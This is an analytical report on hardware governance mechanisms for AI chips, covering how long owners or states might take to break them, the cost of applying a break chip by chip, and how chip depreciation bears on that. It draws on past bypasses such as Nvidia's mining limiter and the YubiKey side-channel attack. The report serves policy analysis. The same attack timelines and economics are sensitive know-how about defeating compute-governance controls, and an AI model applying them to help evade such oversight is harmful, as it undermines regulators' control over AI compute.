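# How much a late hardware attack on AI chips is worth: depreciation, obsolescence and the time needed to break a chip

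## Why the timing of an attack on a governed chip matters

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the A100 and H100. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same job. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps data on more than 180 chip models of this kind. Data centres hold accelerators by the thousand, and AI companies use them to train and run AI models.

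Accelerators are easier to regulate than the data and algorithms also used in AI. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that anyone can copy a dataset, but very few companies can make an advanced chip. The United States already restricts exports of the most capable accelerators, but export rules apply at the point of sale, and smuggling happens afterwards. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the diversion of chips to unauthorised countries, including China, as beyond dispute.

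Some researchers and legislators therefore want to build part of the rule into the chip. A *governed chip* is an AI accelerator with a built-in mechanism that reports or restricts its use. Whoever holds such a chip can try to defeat the mechanism, but a serious attempt on well-protected hardware may take years, and the chip loses value during that time. The attacker's gain depends on how much of the chip's useful life remains when the attack works.

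### What a governed chip does

The proposed mechanisms report where the chip is, report what it computes, or stop it from working without permission.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server, and several servers together can narrow down its position. But O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner who can read out the key can load it onto another chip, which then answers from wherever the regulator expects the original to be.

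Workload reporting needs meters on the chip that count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or memory transfers. The chip signs the totals so that a regulator can tell a genuine report from a forged one. A developer could then show that a training run stayed below a legal threshold without handing over the model or the data.

A licence requirement goes further, because the chip stops or slows down when the licence runs out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. A block generates a random number, an outside authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to a usage allowance. Every operation uses some of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip. The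 allowance also resets to zero each time the chip powers on. Ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a milder scheme from RAND that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its performance.

Ansari rates software that locates a chip by signal delay as near-term, but on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. The law is also unsettled. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced chips to carry security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills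 that senators were considering for the annual defence act. An industry group had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking.

### The owner as attacker

The user of a governed chip may also be its attacker, whereas chip security has mostly meant protecting the user's secrets from outsiders. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get round the chip's governance mechanism, including a company that only wants to evade a regulation.

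Unlike a remote hacker, the owner of a chip can open it, probe it while it runs, ruin some samples and carry on for years without interruption. CNAS warns that vendors do not typically design commercial protections to withstand a well-resourced attacker with this physical access. The same problem arose earlier in nuclear treaty verification. *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* (2001), the record of a workshop discussion, describes this as the classic use of tamper-resistant hardware, since the parties did not trust one another.

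Engineers have several words for protection against physical attack, and the differences matter for timing. O'Gara and colleagues call hardware *tamper-resistant* if it raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all, and *tamper-proof* only if no relevant attacker has the means to defeat its protection. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but does not prevent it. *Tamper-responding* hardware (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") reacts to an intrusion, for instance by blowing fuses or erasing the key that the chip needs to start up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that destroys itself under attack as a tamper-evident chip with enforcement built in.

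Tamper resistance delays an attacker directly. Tamper response does so by using up the attacker's samples, because each failed experiment may ruin a chip. Tamper evidence causes delay only if someone inspects the chip and the owner fears the result. Ansari nevertheless argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states, as in nuclear inspections, because perfect protection is unattainable. None of this is routine engineering for accelerators yet. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems.

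### One method for every chip, or fresh work on each

A laboratory that defeats the mechanism on one chip may have unlocked a million chips or only that one. Smartcard evaluators have long distinguished these cases. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, separates "identification", the work of creating and demonstrating an attack, from "exploitation", the work of repeating it on another device from a written script. Harder attacks score more points, and time counts for more in exploitation, where taking more than a month scores 8 points, compared with 5 in identification. If identification yields a master key shared by all the devices, exploitation scores nothing, because the script already contains the key.

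The same distinction applies to accelerators. A *break* is a repeatable method of defeating the mechanism on one *chip generation*, a family of chips with a common design, such as the H100. *Development time* runs from the start of work on the attack to a working break. *Rollout time* is the further time the attacker needs to apply the break to a whole stock of chips.

An attacker with a stolen signing key that produces licences for every chip of a generation needs almost no time to roll out the attack. Rewiring circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, has to be repeated on each chip. Ansari considers such work economically implausible across thousands of chips, even for a state. Petrie's design is meant to force attackers to work chip by chip. Its blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret to extract, and an attacker would have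 to disable most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the logic beside them.

However, an attacker does not always have to roll out the attack to the whole stock of chips. Some mechanisms limit how many chips may work together. O'Gara and colleagues point out that under such a limit, a few compromised devices could pass training updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate, without any change to the other chips.

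### The planned-obsolescence argument

O'Gara and colleagues briefly argue that replacing chips regularly, which they call planned obsolescence, can help to limit the impact of attacks. They reason that the longer chips stay in use, the longer adversaries have to search for a way past their security. They assume that accelerators last around three years, or that product upgrades come every two, and that designers patch the vulnerabilities of one generation in the next. Attackers would then have to start again. They pair planned obsolescence with diversity of design, which would confine any one break to a fraction of all chips.

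The reasoning has a precedent in smartcards. Under the general evaluation method, an attack is "not practical" if nobody can exploit it within a timescale useful to the attacker. ENISA gives three to five years as a cautious general figure, because issuers normally replace a generation of cards in about that time, but it prefers to decide case by case. An attack that takes a week is useless if the system cancels a card's keys within days of a reported loss, but an attack on a card that holds keys for the whole system may still be useful after a year. A governed chip in the hands of a hostile owner seems closer to the second case, since nobody will report it missing.

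For accelerators, the argument needs chips to have short lives, attacks to be slow, and patches to work.

Three years is a short life for a chip by some estimates. Petrie's sample calculations, for example, provide for five years of licences. The two-year figure is the interval between product generations, not the life of a chip. Old chips still work after a new generation arrives, and an owner who has trouble buying chips has good reason to keep both running.

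O'Gara and colleagues don't estimate how long an attack takes to develop. If chips have a useful life of three years, obsolescence protects them very little from a break that takes six months, but completely from one that takes four years. The starting date also matters. An attacker can begin work when the first chips of a generation go on sale and may keep buying that generation for years, so some of the stock could be nearly new when the break arrives. The effort required also changes over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, both useful to attackers, are getting cheaper.

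Designers can patch only the flaws they know about, and an attacker with a working break has good reason to keep it secret. Some flaws lie in firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and CNAS proposes a security module that would force users to install the corrected version. Forced updates would help the defender sooner than the argument requires. But a flaw in the circuits stays for the life of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable design flaws unless somebody makes a major effort to prevent them. It estimates the cost of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. Even after a complete patch, attackers may keep tools and knowledge that shorten the next attempt.

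### Four lives of one chip

"Chip life" can mean several things. *Accounting life* is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's purchase cost in its accounts. *Service life* is how long the owner keeps the chip running. *Economic life* is how long the chip earns more than its *running cost*, the cash cost of operating it for an hour, mainly power and data-centre space.

The *frontier lifespan* of a chip design, as opposed to an individual chip, runs from the design's release to the last known top-ten model, by training compute, trained on it. Epoch AI has measured it for five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards and found a median of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5.

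Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 on the day it is released, so all four clocks start together. The figures below are invented.

| Life | What ends it | Length in years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lifespan | A developer publishes the last top-ten model trained on the design | 4 |
| Accounting life | The company finishes writing off the purchase price | 6 |
| Economic life | Income falls below running cost | 7 |
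| Service life | The company unplugs the chip | 8 |

An attack that is ready after five years comes too late for frontier training, but the chip still has one year of accounting life left, two years of economic life (profitable work) and three years of service life (operation). This order can change, because a company short of electricity may remove a chip that still earns money, making its service life shorter than its economic life. Accounting life is partly management's choice, and those choices became the subject of a public dispute in 2025.

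### Two durations and a fraction

The delay defeats the attacker if the chips are too old to be useful for the attacker's purpose by the time the break is ready. If they are still useful, the attacker gains something, but the chips' remaining useful life is not enough to calculate how much, because a chip's earnings vary over its life.

Suppose the chip in the example earns $12,000 after running costs in its first year, then $10,000, $8,000, $5,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $500, for a total of $40,000 over seven years. A break at the end of the third year leaves four of the seven years, or 57 percent of the chip's economic life, but only $10,000 of earnings, or 25 percent of the total. This 25 percent is the *remaining value share*, the fraction of a chip's lifetime net earnings that falls after the break is ready. If the chip earned the same amount every year, the share would also be 57 percent.

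A difference of that size can decide whether the attack is worth making. Petrie considers, among other opponents, a clandestine project with $1 billion to spend. If it held 100,000 of these chips, their lifetime net earnings would be $4 billion. On the falling schedule, a break after three years would leave $1 billion of that, no more than the project's budget, and a break after five years would leave $200 million. With level earnings, a break after three years would leave about $2.3 billion.

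These calculations apply to an owner whose chips sit idle until the attack succeeds, such as a smuggler without a licence. An owner who can run permitted work in the meantime loses less by waiting, but also gains less from the attack, because it adds only the forbidden uses. Market earnings may also be the wrong measure for a government that wants one specific military or frontier model. It might pay for an attack that no company would finance, and it might find the chips useless for its purpose while they could still earn good money elsewhere.

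## Estimating when an attack will be ready

To development time and rollout time, an estimate has to add the start date, when the attacker begins work. In years from the release of the chip generation:

Break ready = start date + development time

Last chip unlocked = start date + development time + rollout time

If the attacker starts before the chip's release, the start time is negative. Suppose an attacker starts six months before release, takes three years to develop the break and then unlocks the whole stock over one more year. The first chip is unlocked 2.5 years after release and the last one 3.5 years after. If the attacker works at a steady pace, the average chip is unlocked three years after release. A chip bought two years after release has been idle for six months when the break is ready.

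### When the work can begin

The release date is the natural default for when work on an attack begins, but an attacker can often start earlier by studying a related product. ENISA's smartcard guidance calls this a "sibling product", meaning one already on the market that shares features with the target but has fewer countermeasures or more functions. The security researcher Thomas Roche did this with the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts. According to NinjaLab, the company he co-founded, he found the flaw in an older product that had a similar Infineon security chip and was open to outside programmers, then demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey. Someone attacking a governed chip could start with the previous generation if the designers had kept the same security module.

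Attackers can also start early if the chip's design is published. Ansari reports that one proposal recommends open-source designs for the security processor so that outsiders can audit it. The audit may remove flaws before release, but attackers can read the same files. In the worst case for the defender, the attack is ready on the first day of sales because a backdoor was inserted during design or manufacture. Petrie lists such a backdoor among the threats to his off-switch.

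Export bans delay the start of work on an attack less than one might expect. The United States banned sales of the H100 to China in September 2022, before the chip launched. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen Chinese firms that repair advanced Nvidia chips, two of which said they mostly fixed H100s. Traders were already selling servers with the B200, a newer chip that Nvidia had begun shipping in larger quantities that year. A server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan, or roughly $52,000 per chip.

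An attacker needs far fewer chips for research than for use. ENISA's highest class for access to samples covers attacks that need 100 or more. At the smugglers' price, 100 B200s would cost about $5 million, or 0.5% of the budget of Petrie's $1 billion project. Having to smuggle the chips might therefore delay the start of research by months, but probably not by years.

Some attackers will start late because they have no reason to start sooner. If a mechanism is inactive for its first three years, a company may ignore it until a regulator switches it on. A state that expects it to be switched on has a strong reason to start immediately, so for states it is safer to assume a start date of zero or earlier.

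### What evaluation scores say about development time

Formal security evaluations seem to offer ready estimates. Common Criteria, the international standard for these evaluations, rates an attack by the effort it requires. In the smartcard version, evaluators add up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment, and any special samples from the developer. The total covers both identifying the vulnerability and exploiting it. A product whose easiest attack scores 31 or more gets the top rating, resistance to attackers with "high" potential.

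A hypothetical attack might need five months of development, several kinds of expert, a few samples, public information and custom-built equipment. Under ENISA's tables, identifying this attack scores 18 points: 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 5 for equipment. If a proficient technician with specialised equipment can then repeat it in less than a week per device, exploitation adds 4 points for time, 2 for skill and 4 for equipment. The total is 28, just below the top rating.

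If development took three years instead of five months, the total would still be 28, because the highest time class starts at four months. Evaluators may use that class only when they have measurements from which to extrapolate, and the only verdict beyond it is "not practical". Slower exploitation would change the result. At more than four months per device, the attack would score 34 and the product would reach the top rating. The scores are therefore more useful for judging whether an attack will scale than for predicting how long it will take to develop.

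The evaluations are short. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip and says that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. A certificate means that a competent laboratory found no sufficiently easy attack in that time. It's weak evidence about what a larger team would find in three years. The flaw in the YubiKey's chip went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level.

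### The record of past breaks

Past cases give a more direct estimate. The table lists products that their owners or finders could physically access, and the date of each product's first public break.

| Product | What it protected | On sale | First public break | Who broke it | Did the break scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 30-series graphics cards | Limit on Ethereum mining | February 2021 | August 2021 (partial); May 2022 (full) | Developers of mining software | Yes, as a download |
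| Xbox One, 2013 model | Games and system software | November 2013 | March 2026 | Markus Gaasedelen, security researcher | Not so far; each console needs hardware changes |
| PlayStation 4 | Games and system software | November 2013 | About 2016 | Console hackers | Yes, as software, on consoles with old firmware |
| Intel SGX | Private computation on a processor | 2015 | August 2018 (Foreshadow) | University researchers | Yes, as software, until Intel's patches |
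| Infineon SLE 66 security chip | Encryption keys in PCs | Before 2010 | February 2010 | Christopher Tarnovsky, security researcher | No, one chip at a time |
| NXP P5x security chip | Keys in Google's Titan login device | 2015 or earlier | 2021 | NinjaLab | No, one device at a time |
| Infineon chips, including the YubiKey 5's | Login and signing keys | About 2010 | September 2024 | Thomas Roche, NinjaLab | No, one device at a time |

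The gaps range from six months to 14 years, which is too wide to average, and the reasons for the variation matter more than the midpoint.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's 2021 limiter on cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for a governed chip, because Nvidia sold the hardware with a restriction on one use and the owners had a financial reason to remove it. At the time, people could earn money by running the computations that validated transactions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Graphics cards did this work well, so miners were buying up cards meant for video games. In February 2021, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed.

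Nvidia's mining limiter first failed through the company's own mistake. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, an experimental driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) lifted the restriction in March, and Nvidia withdrew it. Nvidia still extended the limiter to three more models in May. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked* reported that the developers of the mining program NBMiner recovered about 70 percent of full speed in August, although they recommended 68 percent for stability. In October the makers of a rival program, T-Rex, found another way around the limiter, which let users mine a second currency with the idle 30 percent.

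The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the full bypass to 7 May 2022, about fifteen months after the launch. NiceHash, a mining-software company, released it as a program anyone could download. When Tom's Hardware tested it for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, an RTX 3080 Ti's mining speed rose from 77 to about 108 million attempts a second. The bypass did not work at first on two models with a newer limiter, but NiceHash soon recovered 90 percent of their speed.

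Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver, but The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* pointed out that owners could go back to the previous version. A regulator who relies on patches would need some way to stop owners from rolling them back.

The reason for the attack disappeared on 15 September 2022, about four months after the full bypass, when Ethereum stopped using graphics cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports that no other currency was profitable enough to attract the miners, and that Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later.

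The limiter was less effective than the timing of the full bypass alone suggests, because partial bypasses came earlier. It prevented a full bypass for more than three quarters of the period in which it mattered. But a card that went from 50 to 70 percent of full speed in August 2021 gained 20 percentage points for roughly 400 days, equal to 80 days of mining at full speed. The full bypass added the remaining 30 percentage points for 131 days, equal to 39 days. The partial bypass therefore gave its users about twice as much extra mining, even without counting the second currency. The earlier days were also worth more, because mining became less profitable during 2022.

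The bypass came too late to give anyone good reason to buy cards for it. Tom's Hardware put the profit on an RTX 3080 Ti at about $3.50 a day and estimated that a new card would need nearly a year to pay for itself, but only four months were left. Miners who already owned cards could still collect the extra income at almost no cost. An attacker with a warehouse of governed chips would be in the same position as those miners.

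An estimate for a governed chip should therefore give a date for each useful partial break and the share of the forbidden use it restores. The limiter's dates probably belong at the fast end of the range, since its makers were protecting a product line rather than a treaty, and every successful attack on it was a software attack.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One, which went on sale in November 2013, is at the slow end. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a talk by a member of the Xbox team, notes that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games. It explains that Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner might attack it physically, which is also the assumption behind a governed chip. Almost six years after its release, nobody had enabled piracy on it.

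Markus Gaasedelen presented the first major public break of the Xbox One at a security conference in March 2026, more than twelve years after the console's launch. Pure Xbox (2026) reports that Microsoft cannot repair the flaw with a software update. However, the method needs several hardware modifications to each console and works only on the 2013 model.

By then the break had little commercial value. TechSpot (2026) describes the Xbox One as a legacy platform, largely replaced by newer consoles, and expects the practical threat to Microsoft to be limited. It also mentions speculation that developers might build an add-on chip to automate the attack. That would shorten the rollout time, but the attack would still come after the console's commercial peak, as advocates of planned obsolescence hope.

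It would be rash to assume that a governed chip would resist attack for twelve years. That figure is the time until the first public success at a task that Gaasedelen said many had written off as impossible. A funded team that started on the day of release might have needed less time.

### Secure chips and server processors

The attacks on secure chips are better evidence of how long the work takes. Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist, broke an Infineon chip that protected encryption keys in PCs and presented the result in February 2010. CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked* says the work took six months, while Wilson's (2010) *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* says about nine. Tarnovsky believed the method would work on every Infineon chip with the same design. Infineon replied that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking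 one computer". Both statements can be true, since the method could work on the whole family but he still had to apply it to each chip separately.

Roche's work on the YubiKey took longer. The timeline in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2025) starts in 2022. His first attempt at an attack failed, and he succeeded only after reconstructing how the chip's software worked. SC Media reports that he began informing the affected companies on 19 April 2024, so development took between 16 and 28 months. His equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*, so money was evidently not the main obstacle.

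Server processors have a worse record than consoles. Ansari calls the history of Intel's SGX, a protected area for private computation, "cautionary" and names several published attacks on it. Foreshadow appeared in August 2018, about three years after Intel introduced SGX, and could expose the key a processor uses to sign reports about itself. A regulator relying on signed reports from governed chips would fear the same outcome. Intel was able to patch Foreshadow, but researchers later published more attacks.

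### How much the record proves

Every date in the table is an upper bound on when somebody could first have used the break. Roche told the companies about the flaw in April 2024 and the public learned of it in September, so even a researcher who intended to publish kept quiet for more than four months. A state that found the same flaw in 2015 would have told no one, so the gap between release and publication may overstate a secret attacker's delay by years.

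The gap also includes time when nobody was trying very hard. Infineon's flaw lasted 14 years, but Roche needed only about two once he started work. Similarly, according to Roche's longer *EUCLEAK* slides, NXP's chip was last certified in 2015, six years before NinjaLab published the break. For an attacker who starts on the day of release, the working times of six months, nine months and two years are more relevant than the gaps of six and 14 years. But working times are also biased, because researchers who spend two years on a chip and fail rarely publish that result.

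The date of a break also depends on what counts as one. Hackers were running Linux on early PlayStation 4 consoles by about 2016, yet in 2019 Chen still counted the PlayStation 4 as secure against piracy and cheating. Someone who wants to run other software on the console would enter a different date in the table from someone who wants to copy games. For governed chips, the relevant break is one that allows the forbidden use, such as training without a licence, so reading a chip's firmware alone wouldn't count.

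The table leaves out products that nobody has broken. A 2019 version would have left out the Xbox One, which shows how long good protection can last. Suppose five products came out six years ago, and attackers broke three of them after one, two and three years. The average for the broken products is two years. Including the two unbroken products as "at least six years" raises the average to at least 3.6 years. Standard statistical methods can handle such incomplete durations, but they require a list of every product that people seriously attacked, and no such list exists for secret attacks.

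Finally, none of these products is a data-centre accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues point out that most research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smartcards, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and combine several pieces of silicon in one package. Engineers have yet to test many protections under those conditions, which favours the attacker. But AI chips' smaller features and additional layers of wiring make it harder to find the right place to attack. Attackers also have more to gain from AI chips than Xbox hackers did, possibly billions of dollars.

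If an attacker has Petrie's $1 billion and the chip has serious physical protection, it is reasonable to assume that developing the attack would take six months in the fast case, two years in the middle case and five years or more in the slow case. Tarnovsky's work supports the first figure and Roche's the second. The third allows for a design without a convenient flaw, as the Xbox One appears to have been for most of its life. These figures rest on so few cases that they should be used as a range to test a policy against, not as probabilities.

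### Why physical work makes rollout slow

NiceHash's rollout time was close to zero because each miner downloaded and installed the program. If an attack needs work on every chip, its rollout time is the number of chips divided by the number the attacker can process each month.

The Chinese repair trade gives a rough idea of that monthly number. One firm told reporters that it could repair up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, and another gave a figure of 200. If all dozen firms worked at one of those rates, they would take between 17 months and three and a half years to work through a stock of 100,000 chips. At the first firm's price of $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, the work would cost $140–280 million, which a $1 billion project could afford and a state could afford easily.

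Capacity can also grow quickly. The larger firm started working on AI chips in late 2024 and had reached 500 a month by July 2025. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data-centre use. An attacker who expects the break to succeed could set up workshops and train staff while still developing it, so that rollout starts at full speed.

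Altering circuits inside a processor is much harder than repairing a fan or replacing a memory chip. Petrie expects an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to each chip, and notes that the circuits on advanced chips are finer than most editing tools can resolve. If one machine took a week to alter each chip, a hundred machines running all year would finish 5,200 chips, and a stock of 100,000 would take about 19 years. To finish in two years, the attacker would need about 960 machines, each with a skilled operator, and would lose some chips to mistakes.

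Roche's attack falls between these extremes. It needs a few minutes of measurement on each opened device, followed by an hour to a day of computation. At five minutes per device, one bench running around the clock could measure 100,000 devices in just under a year, not counting the time to open them. Ten benches would cut that to five weeks, and the computation can run on many machines at once. An attack that requires physical access to each device can therefore take weeks or decades to roll out, so an estimate has to state how many minutes or days each chip takes.

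When rollout is slow, the attacker can use the first chips before the last are ready. If a two-year rollout proceeds at a steady pace, half the chips are available after one year. Whether that's enough depends on the purpose. A company renting out chips one by one can start earning immediately, but a developer who needs 50,000 chips for a single training run has to wait until that many are ready.

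### What AI does to these estimates

All the cases in the table except the Xbox One predate 2025, and AI has since made some of the work faster. By 2026 AI models had become good at exploiting software flaws, and governed chips would depend on a lot of software, including firmware, drivers and licence servers. The attacks on the mining limiter took skilled programmers six months for a partial result and fifteen for a full one. A similar attack would probably take less time today.

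There is much less evidence that AI helps with physical attacks. O'Gara and colleagues report that newer machine-learning methods defeat some established defences against extracting information from hardware, so AI helps interpret measurements, but it doesn't make an ion beam cut faster or replace a ruined sample.

How much AI shortens development depends on how much of the project is analysis. Suppose an attack takes 24 months to develop, with 16 spent on analysis (studying the design, reconstructing software and interpreting data) and eight on preparing samples and working at the bench. If AI makes the analysis four times as fast, it cuts those 16 months to four and the whole project to 12. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would take eight months. AI shortens rollout even less, because by then the attacker has done most of the analysis and spends the remaining time handling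 chips.

AI also helps the defender search a design for flaws, but the defender has to finish before the chip is manufactured, while the attacker can keep using better models for as long as the chips are worth unlocking. A chip designed in 2026 may be attacked with AI models from 2030. Where software or analysis makes up most of the work, the development times of past attacks are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how long a new one will take.

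## What the depreciation schedules say, and the 2025 dispute over them

The companies that own the most accelerators publish depreciation schedules, which estimate how long their chips will stay useful. Auditors check these schedules. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused several of the companies of assuming lives that were far too long, and investors were still arguing about it a year later.

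### How straight-line depreciation works

Under the straight-line method, a company that buys a $30,000 chip charges the same amount as an expense in every year of the chip's accounting life:

Yearly charge = (purchase price − residual value) ÷ accounting life

Residual value is what the company expects to get for the chip after it stops using it. If the residual value is zero and the accounting life is six years, the company charges $5,000 a year and has charged $15,000 after three years. The remaining $15,000 is the chip's *book value*. With a three-year life, the company would charge $10,000 a year, and the book value would be zero by then.

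The useful life a company assumes for a chip shifts reported profit between years without changing the chip or the cash paid for it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip. Extending its assumed life from four years to eight cuts the yearly depreciation expense from $10,000 to $5,000, which raises reported profit by $5,000 in each of the first four years.

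Residual value can make annual depreciation charges similar even when companies plan to keep a chip for very different lengths of time. Suppose one company keeps the $30,000 chip for six years and then scraps it, while another plans to sell it for $12,000 after three. The first company charges $5,000 a year and the second charges $6,000.

When a company revises its estimate of a chip's life, it spreads the remaining book value over the remaining life and leaves earlier years unchanged. If the owner of the six-year chip decides after three years that it will last only four, it must charge the whole remaining $15,000 in the fourth year. Had it assumed a four-year life from the start, it would have charged $7,500 a year. The National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains that US accounting rules treat such a revision as a new estimate, not as the correction of an error.

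A company starts depreciating a chip when it puts the chip into service. If Nvidia releases a chip in 2026 and a cloud company installs it in 2028, a six-year accounting life ends in 2034, eight years after release. The previous section measures attack times from release, so comparing them with accounting lives requires adding the time between release and installation to the accounting life.

### The schedules in use

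Companies publish a single useful life or a range for servers, usually together with network equipment, and do not give a separate figure for each model of accelerator.

| Company | Accounting life of servers and network equipment | Main changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years (end of 2025) | Servers from 4 to 5 years in 2022 and from 5 to 6 in 2024; some servers and network equipment from 6 to 5 in 2025 |
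| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years (June 2026) | From 4 to 6 years in 2022 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Longer by a year or two from 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most (2025) | 4 to 5 years in 2023, 5 in 2024, 5.5 from January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years (2025) | Longer than in 2020 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years (2025) | 6 years since 2023 |

Small changes in assumed useful life change reported earnings by billions of dollars. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the reduction in Amazon's depreciation at $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, each from adding one year to the equipment's useful life. Alphabet's lengthening added about $3 billion to the earnings it forecast for 2023, according to Elder's *Big tech's $680bn buy-now-book-later problem*.

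In January 2025 Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attribute the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion. The effect grew from $217 million in the first quarter to roughly $500 million in the last as Amazon bought more equipment. In the same month Meta (2025) lengthened the useful life of certain servers and network assets to 5.5 years and expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. The actual reduction was $2.92 billion, or $1.00 of profit per share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

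Amazon and Meta may both have made honest estimates. Amazon rents computing power to customers who can ask for the newest chips, while Meta uses its own chips for work such as ranking advertisements and can decide when an old one is good enough. Amazon's cut also covered only part of its equipment. Still, its stated reason is the best evidence in these schedules that AI shortens the life of hardware, because the decision reduced Amazon's reported profit.

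The earlier extensions are weaker evidence about accelerators. Amazon lengthened the useful lives of its servers in January 2022, before the H100 went on sale, citing improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. Most of the servers affected must have been built around general-purpose processors, which had been improving more slowly than AI chips.

No company in the table appears to have changed the accounting life of its servers in 2026. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced an increase in the accounting life of its data-centre and office buildings from 15 years to 25.

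### Burry's claim

Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, was betting against the AI boom in November 2025. He called stretching asset lives one of the more common frauds of the modern era, and argued that the largest cloud companies replace their AI hardware every two to three years. On that basis he estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Roytburg (2025), in *The ‘Big Short’ investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reports that he put the overstatement of profits at 26.9 percent for Oracle and 20.8 percent for Meta.

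*The Economist* had published a similar calculation in September 2025. According to Roytburg, it found that if Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle depreciated their servers over three years, their combined pre-tax profits would fall by $26 billion a year, or about 8 percent. Depreciating them over two years would double that reduction. If chips lost their value as fast as Nvidia released new ones, which by then was every year, the companies' market value could fall by as much as $4 trillion.

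Burry's total averages about $59 billion a year, more than twice *The Economist*'s figure for a three-year life. He did not necessarily assume much shorter lives, because the size of the understatement also depends on how fast a company's spending is growing.

Suppose a company buys one $30,000 chip every year. From the sixth year on, its annual depreciation is $30,000 whether it uses a six-year schedule (six charges of $5,000) or a three-year one (three charges of $10,000), so the choice of schedule no longer affects its profit. If a new company instead doubles its purchases every year, buying one chip, then two, then four, its depreciation in the third year is $35,000 on the six-year schedule and $70,000 on the three-year one.

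The $176 billion figure combines an assumed chip life of two to three years with a forecast of the companies' spending from 2026 to 2028, and it is large partly because that forecast was high. It isn't evidence for the assumed life, so it doesn't justify using two to three years in an estimate for governed chips.

The case for short chip lives depends on what happens to old chips. Jim Morrow, an investment manager who shares Burry's view, told Roytburg that faster product cycles make hardware obsolete sooner. He compared an old chip to a 2018 laptop that struggles with the latest video-editing program. Richard Jarc, an analyst, estimated the true economic life of an AI chip at one to two years. He dismissed the continued demand for three-year-old H100s because, in his view, AI companies were using investors' money to sell computing below cost.

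If Jarc is right about the subsidy, income from old chips could fall sharply when it runs out. An attack would then be worth much less to someone who hoped to rent out the unlocked chips, but almost as much as before to a state that wanted them for a military project. Neither Jarc nor Morrow shows that old chips stop being useful when new ones come out.

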